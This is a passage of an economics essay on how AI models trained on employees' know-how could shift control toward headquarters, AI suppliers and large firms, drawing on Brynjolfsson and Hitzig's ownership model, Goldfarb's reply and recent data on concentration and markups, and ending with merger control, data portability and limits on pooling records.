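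Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) describes Nadella's argument as both a case for sovereignty and a sales strategy. A company that keeps its data, tests, security and agents on Microsoft's systems can change models easily but may find it very hard to leave Microsoft. Microsoft's own products don't always offer a choice of models. In June, Stratechery could find no documentation showing that Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant, works with any models but Anthropic's.

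The cheapest precaution is to run the company's private tests on a second model every few months, which costs little if the tests already exist. The company then knows, before it has to switch models, how much it would lose by doing so.

### When nothing leaks and the supplier still gains

A supplier can profit from captured know-how without seeing it. Suppose an appliance company can take 100,000 dollars of profit a year from its only competitor by tuning a refund model, and the competitor can do the same. If the supplier charges 120,000 dollars for tuning, neither company buys. At 60,000 dollars, each company is better off tuning whatever the other does. Both tune, their gains cancel out, and each ends up 60,000 dollars poorer. The supplier collects 120,000 dollars, and customers get better refund decisions.

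Qian and colleagues analyse a fuller case, in which one supplier sells tuning and use of the tuned models to two competing firms. They find that cheaper computing raises the supplier's profit and benefits consumers but may lower the two firms' profits. Policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always raise the supplier's profit and lower the firms'. Policies that make them compete harder on price can do the opposite, perhaps because firms that earn less from better quality also spend less on tuning.

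The two appliance companies would have the same problem if they tuned an open-weight model. They would pay for chips and engineers instead of the supplier's fee, and if that also came to 60,000 dollars, each would still be 60,000 dollars worse off. Owning the weights protects a firm from its supplier, but it doesn't stop a competitor from tuning a model too.

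## Does captured know-how concentrate control and power?

Capturing know-how can also change who makes a company's decisions. Suppose the managers of the appliance company's support desks have always settled unusual refunds, because head office couldn't judge those cases from a distance. Once a model settles them about as well as the managers do, head office can run every desk itself. It might then buy a competitor and run that company's desks too. If enough companies did this, fewer people would control more of the economy, and they might gain political influence. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before.

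### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model the shift of control inside a firm with two local managers and a headquarters, like two café managers and their chain's central office. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can spell out in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the earnings. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone if the talks failed, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

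The shares follow a rule called the Shapley value. Each of the three gets the average of what they add by joining the business, taken over every possible order of joining one at a time. The managers can't team up without headquarters.

Two numbers then matter. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times as much an extra hour of effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one, so λ = 1 means no gain. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that hour's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager could get from her own café without headquarters.

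Say that an extra hour is worth 1 when a manager and headquarters work on one café. She joins straight after headquarters, with the other manager still missing, in one order out of six. She joins before headquarters in half the orders, and then produces only what her own café allows. So the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the better reason to work if

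λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α

When λ is 1.5 and α is 0.1, the threshold is 1.3 and central ownership is better, because her reward is 0.25 instead of the 0.22 she would get by owning the café. If α rises to 0.3, the threshold becomes 1.9, so λ falls below it. She would then get 0.32 by owning the café and only 0.25 under central ownership.

The condition is sufficient for central ownership but not necessary, so its failure doesn't prove that managers should own the cafés. Headquarters always works harder when it owns them, and if its effort matters enough, central ownership can be better even though the managers do less.

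Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge to the model. They suppose that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, and that nobody can take that knowledge from her. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, the second café adds nothing, so the coordination gain disappears from the bargaining. Headquarters then has no more reason to work as an owner than as a partner, while each manager loses the α/2 she would have had as an owner. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

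In the model, AI can make local knowledge alienable, so headquarters can own it together with the café, and the λ > 1 + 3α condition applies again. Capturing know-how therefore removes an obstacle to central ownership but does not by itself make it the better choice. In a simpler version that Hitzig presented in September 2025, with one entrepreneur and one headquarters, when knowledge is alienable, the better owner depends on whose effort adds more.

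The refund desks probably have a low λ, since a generous decision at one desk hardly affects the next. Shop restocking has a much higher λ, because the shops share warehouses, lorries and suppliers. Captured know-how should therefore centralise restocking sooner than refunds, even if a model learned both equally well.

### How many cafés can headquarters handle?

Hayek also doubted that one mind could use all the knowledge it would need. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add this by letting headquarters coordinate only K of its N cafés. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is better whenever

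λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two cafés and enough capacity for both, this is the earlier condition. With 100 cafés, α = 0.1 and capacity for all of them, the threshold is 1.10. If headquarters can handle only 50 cafés, the threshold doubles to 2.20. With λ = 1.5, headquarters would need to handle at least 74 cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since a model can process far more of a firm's records at once than a person can.

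The formula compares owning every café with owning none. A real chain could own the 50 it can handle and franchise the rest, so the change is likely to be more gradual than the formula implies.

### The same earnings, divided differently

The three parties in the model choose the owners together, so they centralise only when that increases the total value. A company that already owns its shops and keeps the logs can train an AI model on those logs without anyone's agreement. It may capture know-how to improve its bargaining position, even if the business produces nothing extra.

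Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Two cafés earn 24 in total with everybody taking part, and one café earns 12 with its manager and headquarters. A manager who owns her café can earn 6 alone. If headquarters has a model of the managers' know-how, it can earn 12 without either of them and 18 with one. The Shapley value then gives:

| Arrangement | Each manager | Headquarters |
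|---|---|---|
| Managers own the cafés and the know-how | 9 | 6 |
| Headquarters owns the cafés, managers keep the know-how | 6 | 12 |
| Headquarters owns the cafés and a model of the know-how | 3 | 18 |

Headquarters gets 6 more in the bottom row than in the middle one, so it would pay up to 6 for an AI model that adds nothing to the chain's earnings. The managers lose 3 each, which gives them a good reason to keep what they know out of the records. The theoretical model omits this response because it lets headquarters own knowledge once AI has made it alienable.

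The design of the database may affect how much know-how people share. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing employees' know-how through AI agents, compares one central store with a federated system, which spreads the knowledge across servers. A central store keeps answers available when the expert is asleep or on holiday, but research on why people don't share knowledge suggests that centralising it may make them more reluctant. The proposal includes a working prototype but doesn't measure whether people share more.

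### Knowledge can leave headquarters too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that a chain's tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. A franchise's central staff know how to run a campaign and manage suppliers, while much of what a local café does is already in the franchise manual. If AI makes knowledge transferable, the café owner might get the headquarters' skills and stop needing the chain. With a capable model she could forecast demand, plan her stock and analyse her customers, which used to take a large company's resources.

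Goldfarb also argues that central coordination doesn't require central ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. He expects capable AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no particular reason why it wouldn't.

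Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had accepted part of this. They write that if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, "the logic can run the other way", but that central ownership will still be more attractive where λ is high and α is low. This is a fair answer for cafés that depend on each other. But AI does not change α in their model, whereas the α of Goldfarb's restaurant owner has risen. If AI raised a manager's α from 0.1 to 0.3, a chain with λ = 1.5 would no longer meet the condition, even if its headquarters had captured everything she knew.

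AI's effect on α depends on whose know-how it is. A general model gives the café owner the marketing skills that many headquarters share, because those are in public text. It won't give her this chain's supplier terms or sales history. So general know-how should flow outward more easily than inward, and firm-specific know-how should stay with whoever keeps the records, usually headquarters.

Goldfarb's platforms also leave a good deal of power at the centre. A seller on Amazon chooses her products, but Amazon sees her sales and sets the fees. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, describing how AI may amplify concentration, cite a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI will make one-person billion-dollar companies possible. Goldfarb thinks the same prediction could equally represent radical decentralisation. Such a company would be centralised because one person would own it, but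 decentralised because someone without a large organisation could build it.

### Does Hayek's problem survive?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons why some decisions will stay local. People still read faces and voices better than AI in many settings, rare cases leave little data to learn from, and customers with unusual tastes are hard to predict. Even in an economy run by machines, signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to operate without waiting for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines would also leave gaps, because nobody can foresee every situation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although they expect local decisions to keep an advantage in turbulent times.

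Better models do weaken most of these objections, but they help less with knowledge that doesn't exist until somebody acts. The bank's records couldn't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a chain that stocks the same ice cream in every shop never finds out that one town would have bought peppermint. When a hundred shopkeepers each choose their own stock, some of them discover things that no central record contained. A chain can imitate this by varying its stock on purpose, as large retailers do, but it has to decide what is worth trying, whereas a shopkeeper may get the idea from a conversation with a customer.

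Goldfarb also objects that a model of one firm doesn't support sweeping conclusions about command economies, and he is right that there is a gap. Hayek was comparing a planning board with a market, where firms learn about shortages elsewhere from prices. A firm with a powerful central office still has competitors and still buys at market prices. Even if AI made every firm run from the centre, the economy could remain a market unless the firms also merged.

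### How captured know-how rearranges teams

AI may also move people up or down the hierarchy they work in. Ide and Talamàs describe firms in which workers try problems and take the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". If workers solve a share z of their problems alone, and each question takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

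workers. With h = 0.5, a solver supports 5 workers who each solve 60 per cent alone, or 10 workers who solve 80 per cent.

Firms can then rent AI agents that all know the same amount. If the agents know as much as a worker, they take over routine work and push some human workers into solving harder problems. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising AI, so the remaining workers get less help from experts. If the agents know as much as a solver, the least expert solvers go back to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers gain because expert help becomes cheap. At the appliance company, a desk manager whose judgement a model has captured might return to answering tickets.

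In both cases, a person whose knowledge the AI exactly matches loses income, as the refund agent would if a model were trained to match her. Total wages rise, and the most knowledgeable people always gain.

Who benefits also depends on whether the AI can work alone. If it can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain most, as the novices did with the support tool from 2020, but total output is lower than with AI that does the work itself. A company that turns its suggestion tool into an independent agent therefore changes who benefits from the same captured know-how. We can learn little from the economic model about power between firms, because in it every firm rents the same AI on the same terms and nobody owns a private AI model of anyone's know-how.

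Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask how large firms will become. They separate competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, meaning how well agents work together. In their worked example, the most productive firm size is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination skill of its members. At c = 0.75 the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. If c goes above 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and one giant AI firm takes over any market big enough to absorb its output.

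The formula doesn't include competence. If a model captures how to decide refunds, the company produces more with each agent but gains no new reason to grow. In parts of the analysis by Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, firms shrink because a few people can do more with AI. They stress that these are scenarios rather than forecasts.

They think AI agents still coordinate poorly. Part of their evidence is a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the same study as a reason to expect centralisation, since a single strong agent often does better than a team. Both readings can be right. An agent that can handle the whole job centralises the decisions, but if the job is too big for one agent, the firm needs many and runs into the coordination problem. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed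 less than a tenth of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

### What happened with earlier computers

Companies were moving decisions from shops to headquarters long before language models existed. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a central computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each shop would stock.

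Larger chains also took over much of American retailing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the share of sales held by the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew more, mainly in sales rather than staff.

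This is decent evidence that easier access to information can favour the centre. But most of it concerns stock levels and sales counts, which are codified knowledge. Cheap imports and motorways also helped the big chains. A rise in national concentration doesn't mean shoppers have less choice. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI industry's supply chains, cites research showing that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. When a national chain opens in a town, its national share rises and the town gains another competitor.

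### What has happened with AI

The link between AI and concentration seems to have weakened as AI spread. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measured AI investment by the share of an industry's job adverts that asked for AI skills. They compared growth in that share with changes in sales concentration and in markups, which are prices relative to costs. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share, across nearly 90 American industries.

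| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | 8.1 points higher | 0.1 points higher (not significant) |
| Index of concentration | 30% higher | 0.6% higher (not significant) |
| Average markup | 5% higher | 4% higher |

The figures for the earlier period agree with Babina and colleagues' finding that AI helped firms that were already large. After 2019, AI's link with concentration is close to zero, while its link with markups remains.

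Firooz and colleagues explain this with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. At first only large firms can afford it, and as AI gets cheaper they take sales from other firms. Later, smaller firms adopt it and win back some of those sales. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. Census Bureau surveys put American adoption at about 18 per cent around the start of 2026, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives a more recent Census figure of a quarter. If the model is right, further adoption should reduce concentration.

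The turning point is uncertain. In the version of the model fitted to the economy, 15.2 per cent of firms use AI, which is almost exactly at the peak, so a slightly different fit could put the peak later. The main version also assumes that a firm's own data doesn't improve its AI. When the researchers dropped that assumption, concentration still rose and then fell, which is some evidence against the idea that internal data will keep concentration rising. But the model covers one period at a time, so it can't show a lead that grows over the years.

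The concentration figures cover only publicly listed companies, and job adverts miss firms that just buy a subscription. The table doesn't separate firms that trained models on their own records from firms that used AI in other ways. A large effect of captured know-how in a few industries could also disappear in the average.

Large firms still adopt more AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that listed companies in the top 5 per cent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise than other listed companies, although larger adopters used it less per employee. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that outside the technology sector, firms with deep AI integration had about 20 per cent more staff than firms with minimal adoption, while firms in between had slightly fewer. Size may well cause adoption here, rather than the other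 way round.

*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Adopting older, non-generative AI was not associated with a significant rise in market power. Patenting AI was associated with faster growth in markups, especially in information technology. The evidence that AI increases market power is therefore stronger for firms that develop it than for firms that use it.

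In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), more than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. If AI hasn't yet changed a firm's output, it probably hasn't changed the structure of its industry much either.

The effect on managers' autonomy is the hardest to judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that it will fall, and suggest that others test whether AI adoption is linked to centralised decisions. Among recent studies, Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* comes closest to doing so. In surveys of more than 30,000 American employees up to early 2026, just over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among staff who manage nobody. We can't tell from the surveys whether leaders are using it to take over decisions from the people below them or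 for tasks such as writing emails.

### From market share to political influence

To gain influence over a government, a café chain needs money, control over what people read, or weaker opponents. Taking decisions away from its managers doesn't give it that influence by itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how centralizing decisions could lead to political influence through each of these three means.

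Lobbying is the most familiar way for concentrated economic power to become political power. Suppose a change in the law would be worth 10 million a year to an industry and lobbying for it costs 1 million. If a hundred equal firms share the gain, each gets 100,000 a year, and none would pay for the campaign alone. A firm with half the market would get 5 million, so it would pay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens.

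Captured know-how can increase firms' political power by this route only if it first makes them larger or more profitable. Figures since 2019 point to higher markups among firms that use AI, but no rise in concentration. Higher profits can fund lobbying, but a large group of profitable firms still has trouble agreeing on who should pay for it.

The concern about control over information applies mostly to AI suppliers and platforms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that companies whose systems search, summarise and select the news become gatekeepers of public debate. That position comes from having a very large number of users, so an appliance company doesn't get it by capturing its agents' know-how, and a supplier doesn't need any customer's know-how to get it.

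Captured know-how affects unions more directly. If a model can keep the refund desks open during a strike, the strike costs the company less. Unions also campaign and lobby, so when they are weaker, workers have less influence in politics as well as at work.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a slower effect through education. If headquarters ends up owning whatever managers learn, people have less reason to learn, and they link education to democratic participation and stability. They treat the effect on civic life as an open question, which seems right. A manager can stop studying her neighbourhood's tastes and still vote, so the argument becomes serious only if people cut back on schooling in general.

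They also say that the political consequences depend on how societies hold power to account, as well as on technology. Goldfarb, who hopes for decentralisation, warns that spreading AI's capabilities widely could make cyberattacks and disinformation easier.

### Who would gain?

Captured know-how most clearly shifts power from local managers to headquarters, because headquarters usually owns the records already and doesn't have to beat a competitor to benefit from them. Large firms are the next most likely to gain, since they can spread the cost of capture, but evidence since 2019 suggests their advantage is smaller than many people expected.

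How much AI suppliers gain depends on competition between them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the price of AI depends on what AI agents can produce, and the owners of computing power receive it. The think tank cep judges in *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* that the market for general models has become notably more competitive than it had expected, with open models as workable alternatives. The OECD agrees that the lead in language models keeps changing hands, but sees lasting risks in the concentration of chips, data and skills and in suppliers expanding into neighbouring markets. cep sees more danger in the services built on top of the models, such as agents inside office software. These services are also the ones that handle a customer's know-how, so the firm that runs a company's office software may pose a greater risk to it than the firm that trained the model.

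### Merger control, portability and limits on pooling

Merger control works when a firm gets know-how by buying the companies that hold it, but not when a firm grows by training on its own logs. According to the OECD paper, large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe private equity "roll-ups", in which an investor buys many small businesses in one trade, such as opticians or car washes. Add-on purchases of this kind rose from 43 per cent of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020. A buyer of fifty appliance repair shops could train one model on all their records. Each purchase may look harmless, so regulators would need to judge the series as a whole and consider what the combined records make possible.

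Portability rules let people or firms take their data elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Data Act already include such rights. These rights help most when a company wants to leave a supplier and take its records along, and do much less for the company's competitors. For example, a customer who moves her purchase history to a rival seller brings facts about herself, but not the judgement of the first seller's agents, which stays in the weights of its model.

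Limits on pooling could stop one company from combining records across markets or reusing them for a new purpose, but they could also hurt the firms they are meant to protect. Two small appliance companies would make fewer mistakes if they shared their tickets. A general ban would prevent that, while a larger competitor kept learning from its own tickets. A better rule would let small firms pool, and restrict pooling by firms that already dominate a trade or by a supplier that serves most of the firms in it. Regulators would have to watch the small firms' pools, because competitors who share customer records can also learn each other's prices.

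Firooz and colleagues' model suggests that help with the fixed cost of adopting AI, such as shared tests or common formats for company records, should do more for competition than subsidies that make each use of AI cheaper. When AI spreads because adopting it gets easier, smaller firms start using it, and both concentration and average markups eventually fall. When it spreads because AI gets cheaper or better, concentration still eventually falls, but markups keep rising because firms that already use AI keep part of the savings. In the model, the best subsidy for firms that use AI is about 3 per cent of revenue. Rules that permit open models, which Goldfarb prefers, would also help small firms, as long as they can afford the engineers.

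All these measures deal with relations between firms. Competition law does not cover a head office that takes refund decisions away from its own desk managers. Their protection would have to come from employment contracts, collective bargaining over work data, or laws that require a person to make certain decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to existing requirements of this kind in finance, health and transport. Such a law keeps control local only if the person on the spot has the time and authority to overrule the model, and a desk manager who must approve 400 of its decisions a day has neither.
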